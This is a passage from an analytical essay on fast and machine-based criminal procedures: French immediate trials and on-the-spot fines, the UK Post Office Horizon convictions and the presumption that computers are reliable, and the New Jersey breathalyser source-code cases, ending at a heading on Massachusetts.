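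Asking for time is therefore risky. An innocent man who expects a suspended sentence if convicted will probably go home that night if he accepts trial today, whatever the verdict. If he asks for time to find a witness, he may spend ten weeks in custody. The English defendant who pleads guilty to avoid losing a day's pay faces a similar temptation, but with far less at stake.

### How often immediate trial leads to prison

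LDH reports that 70% of the sentences in these hearings are prison terms. The Ministère de la Justice (2023) found that nearly a third of the people given enforceable prison terms in 2016 had gone through immediate trial. In Marseille, ORDCS (2016), a regional research observatory on crime, watched five months of hearings and found that the defendants were largely poor and isolated, much as in other cities. None of this shows that the procedure itself makes judges harsher, because prosecutors may choose it for the worst cases.

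A study of five courts in western France comes closer to a fair comparison. In *La justice pénale est-elle discriminatoire ?*, Gautron and Retière (2013) took a representative sample of about 7,500 files on adults from 2000, 2003, 2006 and 2009, and analysed the 3,537 that led to a prosecution. They used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant. Immediate trial multiplied the odds of a prison term by 8.4 compared with an ordinary hearing.

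If 15% of defendants would get prison at an ordinary hearing, multiplying the odds by 8.4 raises the figure to about 60%, which is four times as many people. According to LDH's leaflet, the procedure leads to prison eight times as often, which overstates the effect if that figure is a ratio of odds.

Gautron and Retière controlled for the number of offences, the type of the main offence, whether the accused was legally a repeat offender, and how many previous convictions he had. They also controlled for his job, birthplace and housing, and whether he was detained or absent at the time of the hearing. Criminal record is the most important control, since having three or more previous entries multiplied the odds of prison by 37.3.

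The control for the offence is weaker, because two assaults can fall in the same category even if one left a bruise and the other a broken jaw. The study also doesn't control for the strength of the evidence. A prosecutor on the phone knows how serious the injury was and how strong the evidence is, and may choose immediate trial because he already expects a prison sentence. The estimate is also based on a fairly small group, since only 3.2% of cases in the sample, or roughly 110 trials, used the procedure.

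Even a perfect comparison of the two procedures would not isolate the effect of speed, because a defendant in an immediate trial also arrives from a cell under escort. In the study, detention before trial separately multiplied the odds of prison by 8.1.

Still, speed itself could plausibly lead to prison. Social enquiries and psychiatric reports appeared in fewer than 3% of the files, so for the defendant's work and income the court mostly relied on his own word, as noted by a police officer. Lawyers sometimes supplied payslips and contracts. One judge told the researchers that he hesitates to imprison someone with a job because prison would break something. A defendant who has a job but cannot prove it by the afternoon may lose that advantage. The study does not test this directly, and because it measures sentences, it cannot show whether hurried courts convict more innocent people.

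With offence and criminal record held constant, being homeless multiplied the odds of immediate trial by 2.8, being born abroad by 3.1 and being unemployed by 1.8. Magistrates openly explained that they did not expect people without a fixed address to come back for a later hearing. People in these groups would also find it hardest to produce papers at short notice.

### The case for speed

The magistrates' worry had some basis. In cases where defendants had to come to court by themselves, 75% of those with their own address attended, against 35% of the homeless. The commonest kind of judgment in absence multiplied the odds of prison by 7.4, almost as much as immediate trial did. For a homeless defendant the realistic alternative to a rushed hearing with a lawyer may be a later hearing that he misses, and on these figures the second is hardly safer. (People who miss hearings may differ in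 other ways, so the two numbers only allow a rough comparison.)

Speed can also reduce detention. A suspect whom a judge would have kept in prison during a long investigation gets a verdict within days, and goes home if acquitted. Witnesses remember more, and injuries are still visible. The victim need not wait a year for a hearing, and may leave court with a compensation order and a ban on the offender contacting them.

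These benefits are real, although the outcome studies did not measure them. The argument about fresh evidence is the least convincing, because the police have collected nearly all the evidence available on the first day. The defence may need footage from a shop across the road. French law generally requires operators of public security cameras to delete recordings within a month, so a four-week adjournment helps only if somebody asks for the footage at the start.

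### A criminal penalty issued in the street

The fixed fine for criminal offences (*amende forfaitaire délictuelle*) saves even more time. Parliament created it in 2016 by extending the system for traffic tickets to some *délits*, the middle category of French crimes, which includes drug use and driving without a licence or insurance. An officer records the offence electronically on the spot, without an investigation, and a national agency for automated processing handles the fine. The officer decides that an offence took place and the law sets the amount, so this is not an automated determination in the strict sense, but nobody considers the recipient's side before the penalty arrives.

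In April 2026 Damien Cazé of the Court of Auditors, which examines public spending, presented the first full review of the scheme to deputies. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 081* (2026) records his findings. Officers issued 497,600 of these fines in 2024, nine times as many as in 2019 and equal to a tenth of all recorded *délits*. By the court's count, Parliament had made 91 offences eligible, but only 30 were in use, 16 of them on a trial basis. Some of the others are hard to establish on the street. For instance, an officer may need to read the rules of a block of flats to know whether a group is occupying its entrance illegally.

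Prosecutors in Rennes check the electronic records for mistakes before the notices go out. Between 2019 and 2024 they sent 50,000 doubtful fines to local prosecutors, who dropped 79% of them. About 13,000 of the dropped fines, a third, involved no offence or one that the officer had not properly established. Cazé put the overall rate of irregular fines at 8.6%. The share of wrongful fines may be different, because a guilty person can receive a badly drafted fine, and a check on paper would miss a well-drafted record of something that never happened.

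An on-the-spot fine enters the criminal record once the recipient pays it, which counts as an admission, or once the time for contesting it runs out, according to an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale. Until 2026 only judicial authorities could see the entry. The amendment's supporters thought this unfair because some employers can see the record of a person convicted of the same offence in court. Unlike someone fined on the spot, however, that person had a hearing before the conviction was recorded.

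### Forty-five days and a deposit

The recipient has 45 days to pay or contest the fine, and 60 to pay online. This is long by the standards of immediate trial and more than twice the 21 days in the English paper procedure. The main obstacle to contesting is the deposit, which can reach €1,600. For most of these offences, the recipient must first pay a deposit and send proof of it by registered letter or online, according to another amendment in the Assemblée nationale.

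The Défenseur des droits, France's independent ombudsman, recommended abolishing the procedure in May 2023, according to Vie publique's *Amende forfaitaire délictuelle* (2023). The ombudsman's *Le droit au juge* (2026) reports that the authorities had rejected many challenges because the person had not paid the deposit. Often the person could not afford it or had not understood that it was compulsory. The law also requires people to use a particular form to challenge a fine, without exceptions, and makes no allowance for poverty. The report singles out Travellers, whom police can fine for camping illegally on someone else's land.

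About 10% of recipients contest their fines. Only 24% pay at the first stage, so most people seem to do neither. Some don't know about the fine, because 15.5% of the letters sent in 2024 never reached the recipient. Those who contest have decent prospects. Cazé gave the example of driving without insurance, for which the fixed fine is €750 but courts impose €383 on average. Most often the prosecutor asks for proof of insurance and then drops the case. People who pay promptly can therefore end up worse off than those who contest.

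Ministers had three months to reply to the 2023 recommendation. In a 2026 written question published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy was still asking the interior minister how he would respond to the ombudsman and the Court of Auditors. The government says the scheme relieves the courts of very common offences and lets the police punish them at once. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, has twice upheld it. When the auditors proposed that police forces check the fines internally, the gendarmerie and the Paris police accepted, but the national police directorate and senior interior ministry officials opposed the checks as too slow for a fast procedure.

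Parliament then extended the scheme through the "Ripost" law on everyday security, adopted in July 2026, which added a €300 fine for attending an illegal rave. The Constitutional Council struck out another new fine, for possessing or supplying fireworks, because officers could not easily establish the offence on the spot, as La Gazette France's *Sécurité du quotidien* reported. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, said the law would also record these fines in bulletin no. 2 of the criminal record (Başhoruz (2026), in *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST*). Public bodies and certain employers can consult that bulletin, for example when they vet applicants for sensitive jobs, so letting the deadline pass could now also harm a person's job prospects.

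### How Strasbourg judges defence time

When the European Court of Human Rights decides whether the defence had adequate time, it looks at how complex the case was, what stage it had reached, and whether the accused had a lawyer and asked for more time. Fast procedures are not in themselves a violation. In *Campbell and Fell v. the United Kingdom* (1984), the court found that five days was adequate for a prisoner to prepare for a disciplinary hearing, and noted that he had apparently not asked for an adjournment.

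In *Borisova v. Bulgaria* (2006), police arrested a woman for a minor public-order offence, and a judge sentenced her to a short period of detention after she had spent a few hours in custody with no lawyer and no contact with the outside world. The European Court of Human Rights found that this was too little time to prepare a defence. French immediate trial is as fast but provides a lawyer and a right to postpone, which probably makes it compatible with the Convention in most cases. The case for compatibility is weaker when a defendant gives up the postponement because he fears prison.

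Two Russian cases show that the time a defence needs depends on the size of the file. In *Yukos v. Russia* (2011), the oil company had four days to study at least 43,000 pages before a court ruled on its tax penalties, and the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. In *Khodorkovskiy and Lebedev v. Russia* (2013), the company's former head had five months and 18 days for more than 55,000 pages, with a team of lawyers, and the European Court found the time sufficient. That is more than 10,000 pages a day in the first case and a little over 300 in the second. The European Court does not use such a ratio as a test. Nobody reads 300 pages of evidence closely every day for months, but a team can divide them up and search for what matters.

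The Défenseur des droits notes that the same court has accepted deposits for ordinary traffic offences, while warning that an excessive amount could destroy the right to a hearing. The maximum deposit for those offences in France is €450. It is uncertain whether the court would accept a deposit of €1,600 from someone with little income.

### How long errors take to surface

Some mistakes take far longer to find than any of these procedures allow. The National Registry of Exonerations, a project of American universities, recorded 147 exonerations in 2024. Those exonerated had spent an average of 13.5 years in prison, about 70 times the longest adjournment in the French bill. Such errors typically come to light when a witness withdraws a statement, a laboratory retests a sample or somebody finds a document that the police never disclosed. A few more weeks before trial would have exposed few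 of them.

The registry mostly covers serious crimes, because lawyers and journalists rarely spend years on a case that ended in a short sentence. It does include one group of minor cases that are more like those behind the French fines. In Harris County, Texas, more than a hundred people pleaded guilty to drug offences, many of them soon after arrest, before laboratory tests showed that they had possessed no illegal drugs. The courts could clear them because the laboratory kept testing the samples after the pleas.

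Cazé told the French deputies that fines for drug use raise the same difficulty. Officers cannot always analyse the substance on the spot, and the case often collapses if the recipient contests the fine. Challenges to these fines rose 49-fold between 2021 and 2024. If the recipient pays, the case is closed and usually no one has a reason to test the substance.

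## The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

The British Post Office began prosecuting sub-postmasters over losses in its Horizon accounting system in 2000, and Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024. The defendants usually had lawyers and months to prepare, and many could have had a jury trial. Lack of time hindered them less than lack of access to the records of the software's faults, which the Post Office's contractor, Fujitsu, kept. The courts also presumed that the computer had worked, and that presumption is still part of English law.

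### From a shortfall to a criminal charge

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run local post offices, often inside a shop. The Post Office began installing Horizon in their branches in 1999. Staff entered every sale, pension payment and cash delivery, and the system worked out how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period the sub-postmaster counted what was there. If the count came to less than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

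Theft can cause a shortfall, but so can a miscounted till, a mistyped deposit or a software fault. The sub-postmasters' contract made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office demanded payment for any shortfall they could not explain.

From 2005, a branch could not move into the next accounting period until the sub-postmaster had accepted the figures, and Horizon had no button for disputing them. If the figures showed a shortfall, she could pay it herself, have the Post Office record it as a debt, or declare cash she did not have. Some sub-postmasters declared the missing cash to keep the branch open, hoping the error would correct itself. Knowingly signing a false figure can amount to false accounting, which carries a maximum sentence of seven years. A software fault could therefore make an honest sub-postmaster appear to have stolen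 money, then pressure her into signing false accounts that looked like an attempt to hide the theft.

The Post Office investigated and prosecuted most of these cases itself. It often charged theft and then accepted a guilty plea to false accounting if the sub-postmaster repaid the money. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, accepted such a deal in 2007 over a shortfall of about £36,000. The Post Office's own investigator had found no evidence of theft.

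### Two faults

In 2005 a fault caused false shortfalls at the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk. Larger branches divided their cash into "stock units", roughly one for each clerk, and recorded any transfer between them. The terminals in a branch were supposed to share these records, but sometimes one stopped receiving updates. A clerk could then accept a transfer of, say, £3,000 on one terminal, while another terminal still showed it as waiting and let someone accept it again. Horizon then counted £6,000 as received, so the branch seemed to be missing £3,000 that had never existed. The fault dated from at least 2000, and Fujitsu did not release a fix until 2006.

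Another fault appeared in 2015 at a branch serving Dalmellington in Ayrshire, where a clerk recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen failed to close, so she kept pressing the key, and each press recorded the delivery again. Horizon registered four deliveries, totalling £32,000, so the branch seemed to have lost £24,000. This fault was easier to detect because the same package appeared four times. Fujitsu found more than 100 similar incidents over the previous five years, and staff had corrected nearly all of them.

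Such faults can be rare and still harm many people. If 12,000 branches each submit monthly accounts for 15 years, they submit 2.16 million accounts. If one in 5,000 of these contains a large false shortfall, the system produces 432 false shortfalls even though it is right 99.98% of the time. Investigators look at the branches with shortfalls, so false ones could make up a large share of their cases, just as most people flagged by a good screening test can be innocent.

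The rise in convictions was a reason to check Horizon for faults. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) gives more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the preceding 11 years. Other accounts give just over 700, probably because they count only the Post Office's own prosecutions. The increase alone did not prove a fault, because a better system could also have caught more thieves. But somebody needed to find out which explanation was right, and the Post Office had the means to do so.

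### The presumption that the computer worked

Until 2000, section 69 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* put the burden on whoever relied on a computer record. A court could admit a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact only if that party showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking it inaccurate because of improper use, and that "at all material times the computer was operating properly" or any malfunction had not affected the document's accuracy (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

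In 1997 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law, advised Parliament to repeal the section without replacing it, and Parliament did so in 1999. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the Post Office had argued for the change in its response to the Commission. The barrister Paul Marshall has criticised the Commission for assuming that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them. Callendar Square is a counterexample, because the clerks had done nothing wrong and their screens gave them no warning.

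After section 69 was repealed, courts applied a rebuttable common-law presumption that a computer was working properly at the relevant time. If there is evidence that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution has to prove that it worked. In theory this requires little of the defendant, who only has to raise the issue, not prove a fault.

In practice, a defendant needs evidence even to raise the issue, and a sub-postmaster had little. She could print recent transactions and reports from her own counter, but could not inspect the program, Fujitsu's fault records or other branches' accounts. The prosecution had the information she lacked, but could wait for her to identify a fault. If she said that she had taken nothing and the computer must be wrong, it could reply that she had identified none.

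It is less clear that section 69 would have saved her. In *R v Shephard* (1993) the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working, so the party relying on a computer did not necessarily need an expert. After the repeal, Fujitsu employees still put a paragraph modelled on section 69 in their witness statements, declaring that the system had worked properly. A certificate is of little use if the person signing it doesn't know about the faults or doesn't mention them. The old rule would have helped most if judges had insisted on seeing the records behind the certificate.

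### The trial of Seema Misra

Seema Misra took over the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, in June 2005. In January 2008 auditors found a shortfall of about £74,000. She admitted false accounting but denied theft. Shortly before her trial was due in 2009, she read a Computer Weekly article about seven other sub-postmasters with unexplained losses, and the court postponed the trial so that experts could examine Horizon.

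Her lawyers asked for the log of known errors, the records of changes to the software and her branch's transaction data. They also wanted their expert, Charles McLachlan, to see how Post Office staff in Chesterfield corrected branch accounts. The prosecution supplied about a year of transaction data, although she had run the branch for two and a half years. It did not hand over the error log. The defence argued that a fair trial was impossible without more disclosure, but the court refused to stop the case.

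The trial took place at Guildford Crown Court in October 2010. Without the fault records, McLachlan could do little more than suggest ways the system might have gone wrong. The prosecution's expert was Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had worked on Horizon for years and knew far more about it than McLachlan did. The jury heard about Callendar Square, but Jenkins said that Fujitsu had fixed the fault and that her data showed no sign of it. In summing up, the judge told the jury that there was no direct evidence that she had taken money, and no evidence of unusual spending or hidden cash. The jury still convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

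Fujitsu's records would have shown that engineers had known of the Callendar Square problem for years, and that it had recurred at several branches and was still unfixed during her first months at West Byfleet. Other records described a newer bug. In 2010, if a user cancelled at a certain point while closing an accounting period, a discrepancy could disappear from the branch's screen but remain in the central accounts. This bug affected about 60 branches. Jenkins had written a note about it in September, and a copy reached a Post Office lawyer three days before the trial. The lawyer later told the public inquiry that he had not known about the bug.

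That bug could not have caused Misra's losses, because it arose in a version of Horizon introduced after she left the branch. The older records might not have proved that a fault affected her accounts either. But the prosecution had to prove theft, and its case depended on the claim that Horizon was reliable and that serious faults would be noticed. Evidence of hidden faults elsewhere might well have given the jury a reasonable doubt.

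Misra had a lawyer, an expert and 33 months between the audit and the trial, far more than most defendants in fast procedures get. More time would not have helped her, because the missing documents were in someone else's files.

In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Jenkins had failed to reveal bugs he knew about and that people already convicted might need to be told. Misra learned of this advice only in 2020.

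### How the courts reversed the convictions

The breakthrough came when 555 sub-postmasters brought a civil case against the Post Office in the High Court and obtained thousands of Fujitsu's fault records. Outside investors paid for the litigation. The Post Office spent more than £100 million fighting the case, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In December 2019 it agreed to pay £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' costs.

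Days later the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled on the software in *Bates v Post Office*. He found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs in both the original and its 2010 replacement had caused false shortfalls. Fujitsu staff could also alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied.

A civil judgment cannot cancel a criminal conviction. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, an independent body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent cases back to the courts. The Crown Court overturned the first six convictions in December 2020. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021) the Court of Appeal quashed another 39, including Misra's and Hamilton's, ten and a half years after the Guildford verdict. It upheld three because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon.

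The Court of Appeal held that the 39 defendants could not have had fair trials and that prosecuting them at all was an affront to justice. The Post Office had treated shortfalls shown by an unreliable system as proven losses. It left the defendants to show that nothing was missing and failed to disclose the material they needed to do so. The court criticised the prosecutor's conduct, not the presumption itself, but the effect on the defendants was the same as if the law had required them to prove their innocence.

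### Why Parliament stepped in

By January 2024, when a television drama about the scandal caused a public outcry, the courts had overturned about 95 of more than 900 convictions. At roughly 30 a year, overturning the rest would have taken more than 25 years. Most of those convicted had also not appealed. Some had died, and others no longer trusted the justice system or could not face another case. Many old files had disappeared, which made it hard to show that a particular conviction had depended on Horizon.

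The *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 May 2024, without people having to apply. The convictions had to meet conditions on the type and date of the offence, the prosecutor, the person's work in a post office and the use of Horizon at the branch. Nobody had to weigh the evidence in each case, so the Act cleared people by category, and an automated procedure might convict people in much the same way. Scotland passed its own Act.

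The two main objections were that Parliament was overruling the courts, which could set a bad precedent, and that the Act would clear some people who had stolen. Ministers accepted both risks to act quickly. They required anyone claiming compensation under the scheme for these convictions to sign a statement of innocence, so that a guilty person who claimed would risk prosecution for fraud. I think accepting the risks was reasonable, given that many innocent people were elderly and had already waited 15 years or more. It would be much harder to justify where courts could review the cases quickly and the evidence still existed.

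The Act did not cover convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld, or prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions. The department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported that the department's reviews of those cases were slow and still unfinished.

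The Act also did not cover Capture, an earlier accounting program that the Post Office distributed on floppy disks. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said there were fewer than 30 Capture cases. In March 2026 he told the House of Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal, brought on behalf of a woman who had died (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

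### Proposals to change the presumption

The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It suggested that any reform should cover evidence "generated by software", such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection programs, but not material that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages and photographs. The distinction is sensible, but the ministry classed breathalyser readouts as recorded material. A breathalyser calculates a number from a sensor's signal, so its readout seems to be generated by software.

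PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, proposed three levels of scrutiny for different types of software, with the burden of proving reliability on the prosecution and the software's developers rather than the defendant. A graded system would avoid holding an ordinary email to the same standard as a facial recognition match, but it would need clear boundaries, or lawyers would spend time arguing about which level applied.

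The main objection to reform is that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked could slow trials, since computer evidence appears in almost every criminal case. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* also attributed the Horizon convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a change to the presumption would not prevent.

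Misra's case partly supports the ministry. The prosecution called an expert to defend Horizon rather than relying only on the presumption, and the missing records did the most damage. But the presumption can also make records harder to obtain, because a request for a computer's error log can look speculative when the court already assumes the computer is reliable. If the prosecution had to prove reliability, it would have to examine the log itself and would find it harder to explain why the defence can't see it.

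In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have brought back section 69. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, agreed that the presumption could create "an enormous obstacle for defendants" (the exchange is on Parallel Parliament). But she warned that the amendment could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because it would also apply to routine material such as text messages, medical records and DVLA printouts. She saw a better case for a rule limited to convictions based solely or mainly on computer evidence.

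That narrower rule would have covered Misra. It might also cover many car tax cases, where a DVLA printout can be almost the only evidence, so it would not exclude everything the minister considered routine. In response to the objection about volume, Baroness Kidron, who has campaigned on the issue for years, argued that leaving computer evidence untested becomes less acceptable as its use spreads.

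Chakrabarti proposed a more flexible version on 10 March. It would remove the presumption but let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it or reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Rules of court would give the defence a fair opportunity to test the evidence. This largely answers the fear of a standstill, because nobody would challenge most text messages.

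Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer and another longstanding campaigner, cited a letter from the minister about the rules on digital evidence in other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He pointed out that criminal courts in those countries had kept working. The comparison shows that stricter rules are workable, but it does not show how carefully the courts apply them.

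Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the government indicated that it would address the problem through guidance for prosecutors and the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Rules can improve disclosure and require earlier notice of disputes about software. Arbuthnot complained that this approach would leave the presumption in place. Kidron asked how a defendant could challenge a glitch without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

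### The position in late 2026

The Bill became the *Victims and Courts Act 2026* in May, without Chakrabarti's amendment. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee did not discuss computer evidence at its meeting ten days after the March debate, according to its *20 March 2026 minutes* (2026). Its next set of rule changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect in October and did not change the parts on disclosure, expert evidence and hearsay. In September, 17 months after the call for evidence closed, the ministry's page for it still showed no outcome.

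In July the Home Office published *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), the government's long response to two reviews of disclosure, the prosecution's duty to give the defence material that may help it. The response does not discuss the presumption of reliability. Much of it concerns guidance, training and the management of cases in court. Its discussion of software covers tools that help investigators and prosecutors handle large amounts of material, not programs like Horizon that create the evidence.

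Some of its proposals could still help a future defendant in Misra's position. The government accepted in principle that the defence should be able to propose search terms for material the prosecution holds but does not plan to use. It also agreed that when the Court of Appeal quashes a conviction because of a disclosure failure, prosecutors should review what went wrong and consider whether other cases are affected. It has not decided how this should apply to private prosecutors. The official code on how investigators record and reveal evidence formally applies only to the police, and the government promised only to keep considering whether to extend it.

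The government sees value in another proposal that could make such a defence harder. Without good cause, the defence could not raise disclosure issues at trial that it had not raised at an earlier hearing. Judges would have to protect the right to a fair trial, and a newly discovered fault should count as good cause. But Misra raised Horizon late because she did not know others had the same problem until she read about them in a magazine.

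A defendant in England and Wales still needs some evidence of a malfunction before the prosecution has to prove that the computer worked. She can ask for the fault records, but she may first have to persuade a judge that they are relevant, without having seen them.

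## Breath-alcohol machines in the United States

Every American state makes it an offence to drive with a blood-alcohol concentration at or above a fixed limit, 0.05% in Utah and 0.08% elsewhere, whether or not the alcohol affected the driving. Prosecutors usually prove the concentration with a breath machine. A court that accepts a breath reading of 0.08% has much less left to decide than a jury in the Horizon cases, which still had to decide whether a shortfall meant theft. The breath reading proves the element that a driver is most likely to dispute.

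### How a number became the offence

New Jersey reached this rule in stages, according to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008). From 1951, a concentration of 0.15% created only a presumption that the driver was drunk. The legislature lowered the figure to 0.10% in 1977, and in 1983 it made driving at that level an offence in itself (a *per se* offence). A 2003 amendment reduced the limit to 0.08% and tied the penalty to the driver's alcohol concentration. A first offender lost their licence for three months at 0.08% and for at least seven months at 0.10%.

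The same court had already ruled in *State v. Tischio* (1987) that a test taken within a reasonable time after driving was enough. Drivers could not argue that their alcohol level had been lower on the road and had risen by the time of the test.

In *Trial by Machine* (2016), Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, treats such laws as part of a wider trend. She argues that legislatures have replaced a judgement about whether someone drove dangerously with a proxy that a machine can measure. She thinks American criminal justice has adopted machines unevenly, with too little attention to their hidden errors, the crudeness of the proxies and the loss of human discretion. She doesn't want to remove the machines, and points out that others could counter human bias if anyone had a political reason to build them.

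The case for a fixed limit is also strong, but it depends on accurate readings. By 1983 research had found that almost all drivers were impaired at 0.10%, and relying on a measurement probably treats drivers more equally than relying on an officer's impression of slurred speech.

### From breath to blood

New Jersey's machine in *Chun* was the Alcotest 7110, made by Draeger. After an arrest, an officer watches the driver for 20 minutes so that alcohol left in the mouth can disperse. The driver then blows into a chamber, and the machine passes infrared light through the breath. Alcohol absorbs some of the light. The alcohol concentration is ln(*I*₀/*I*) divided by *kL*, where *I*₀ is the intensity of the light entering the chamber, *I* is the intensity reaching the detector, *k* is how strongly alcohol absorbs the light, and *L* is the length of the light's path. Technicians calibrate the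 machine with vapours of known alcohol concentration. A fuel cell takes a second measurement from the electricity that alcohol produces as it oxidises.

The machine then converts the breath measurement to a blood-alcohol level by assuming that 2,100 millilitres of breath hold as much alcohol as one millilitre of blood. The true ratio varies between people. For someone whose ratio is 1,900 to 1, the machine would report a blood level of 0.075% as 0.083%. The court found that the standard ratio understates the level for the vast majority and wrongly puts very few people over the limit. Some other states define the limit as grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath, so an unusual ratio is no longer a defence there.

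Each driver gives two samples, which produce four readings. The machine reports the lowest and drops the third decimal place, so 0.089% becomes 0.08%.

### A reading just over the limit

Suppose a single reading is 0.082% and the standard uncertainty is 0.004, meaning that about two-thirds of readings fall within 0.004 of the true value (these figures are invented). If the errors follow a normal distribution and the court knows nothing else about the driver, the chance that the true value is below the 0.080% limit is Φ((0.080 − 0.082)/0.004) = Φ(−0.5), or about 31%, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

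| Reading | Chance that the true value is below 0.080% |
|---|---|
| 0.081% | 40% |
| 0.082% | 31% |
| 0.084% | 16% |
| 0.086% | 7% |
| 0.090% | 0.6% |

The reading would have to be almost 0.086% before the chance of innocence fell to 8%, the figure at the threshold in *Mercy*.

Taking the lowest of four readings protects drivers well against random error. A driver whose true level is 0.078% has a 31% chance of a single reading at or above 0.080%. If the four errors are independent, the chance that all four readings are that high is 0.31⁴, or just under 1%. Taking the lowest reading does not protect against calibration error, which shifts all four readings together. If the whole error came from calibration, the chance of four readings that high would still be 31%.

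### The source code in *State v. Chun*

Twenty drivers from Middlesex County challenged the Alcotest, and courts put more than 10,000 cases on hold during the challenge, according to Claims Journal's *New Jersey High Court to Weigh Alcohol Test Reliability* (2013). Draeger, the machine's manufacturer, was not a party to the case. It declined an invitation to join and refused to disclose its source code under any circumstances. A retired judge, appointed as special master to hear the evidence, took four months of testimony without the code and found the machine reliable.

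Draeger joined the case only after that finding. The supreme court then sent the case back so that the defence could examine the code, and each side hired its own software firm.

The most serious fault affected drivers who gave a third sample, which the machine required when the first two disagreed too much. Three samples produce six readings, but the programmer had set aside memory for only four. The program lost the second fuel-cell reading, and if that was the lowest, it reported the next lowest. For example, the infrared and fuel-cell readings might be 0.102 and 0.103, then 0.081 and 0.079, then 0.083 and 0.082. The last two samples agree, so the correct result is the lowest reading, 0.079, truncated to 0.07%. The program would have reported 0.08%, enough to convict. About 5% of drivers might ordinarily have needed a third sample, but the State had doubled the permitted disagreement between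 samples, which made third samples rarer and partly hid the fault.

The code also contained an adjustment for ageing fuel cells, which raised the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the difference between it and the infrared reading. Draeger had promoted the two measurements as "completely independent". Neither software firm noticed the adjustment, and the court learned of it because Draeger's programmer mentioned it near the end of his testimony. The court thought the adjustment was scientifically sound, but the episode suggests that the defence may need to question the programmer as well as have access to the code.

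Draeger had also switched off a feature that shut the machine down after a catastrophic error. The defence expert claimed to have found thousands of further programming errors, but the court regarded them as matters of style or theory.

The court found the Alcotest generally reliable and let the prosecutions continue, on conditions. The State had to recalculate every result that had been based on three samples, return to the narrower range of disagreement and correct the software. It also had to calibrate the machines every six months instead of every year and give detailed public notice of later changes to the program. Defence lawyers would receive 12 documents about calibration and accuracy in every case, and Draeger had to offer them training at a reasonable price. In 2013 the court rejected a claim that the State had not complied, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court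 Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013).

The court had thought it a strong argument that the code hardly matters if a machine correctly measures samples of known strength. The memory fault is a good counterexample, because tests with such samples would probably not have revealed a mistake that arose only when the program compared three samples from one driver.

The court also held that the printout was not testimony, so the constitutional right to confront witnesses did not apply to it. The officer who ran the test must be available for questioning, but can describe only how the test went, not how the program calculated its figure.

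### A skipped temperature check

The conditions in *Chun* depended on technicians calibrating the machines properly. In 2016 New Jersey charged a state trooper, Marc Dennis, with skipping a calibration step and falsely certifying that he had done it. The New Jersey Supreme Court decided the consequences for the drivers in *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018).

During calibration a heated alcohol solution gives off a vapour that stands in for breath. A warmer solution gives off more alcohol, so the technician must check, with a thermometer traceable to national standards, that it is within 0.2 degrees of 34°C. If the solution is colder than it should be, the vapour is too weak, and the machine will read too high from then on. A defence expert testified that an error of one degree would change the readings by 7%, which would raise a true 0.075% to just over 0.080%. (The court's own example gives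 0.082%, a slightly larger change.)

The State argued that the check with a separate thermometer was redundant because two other probes measured the temperature, and that no other state using the Alcotest required it. But Draeger had made and calibrated both probes, so one mistake in its laboratory could affect both. The scientist who designed the procedure had added the separate thermometer for that reason. The court ruled that results from machines calibrated without it were inadmissible.

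The State alleged that Dennis had skipped the check on three machines, but 20,667 people had given breath samples on machines he had calibrated. Neither number shows how many readings were wrong. The State took about a year to notify the drivers, so the court relaxed the five-year deadline for challenging a conviction. Eileen Cassidy had pleaded guilty solely because of her reading, and she died before the court cleared her.

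An old conviction can also increase a later sentence. In *State of New Jersey vs. Thomas Zingis*, a New Jersey appeal court ordered that a repeat offender be sentenced as a first offender, because the State had not proved that his earlier conviction was unaffected by Dennis's work. When the case went to the New Jersey Supreme Court, a special adjudicator wrote a 370-page report on the aftermath. The parties still disagreed about the availability of a 180-page spreadsheet listing calibrations across the state from 2008 to 2016.

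### The missing worksheets in Massachusetts

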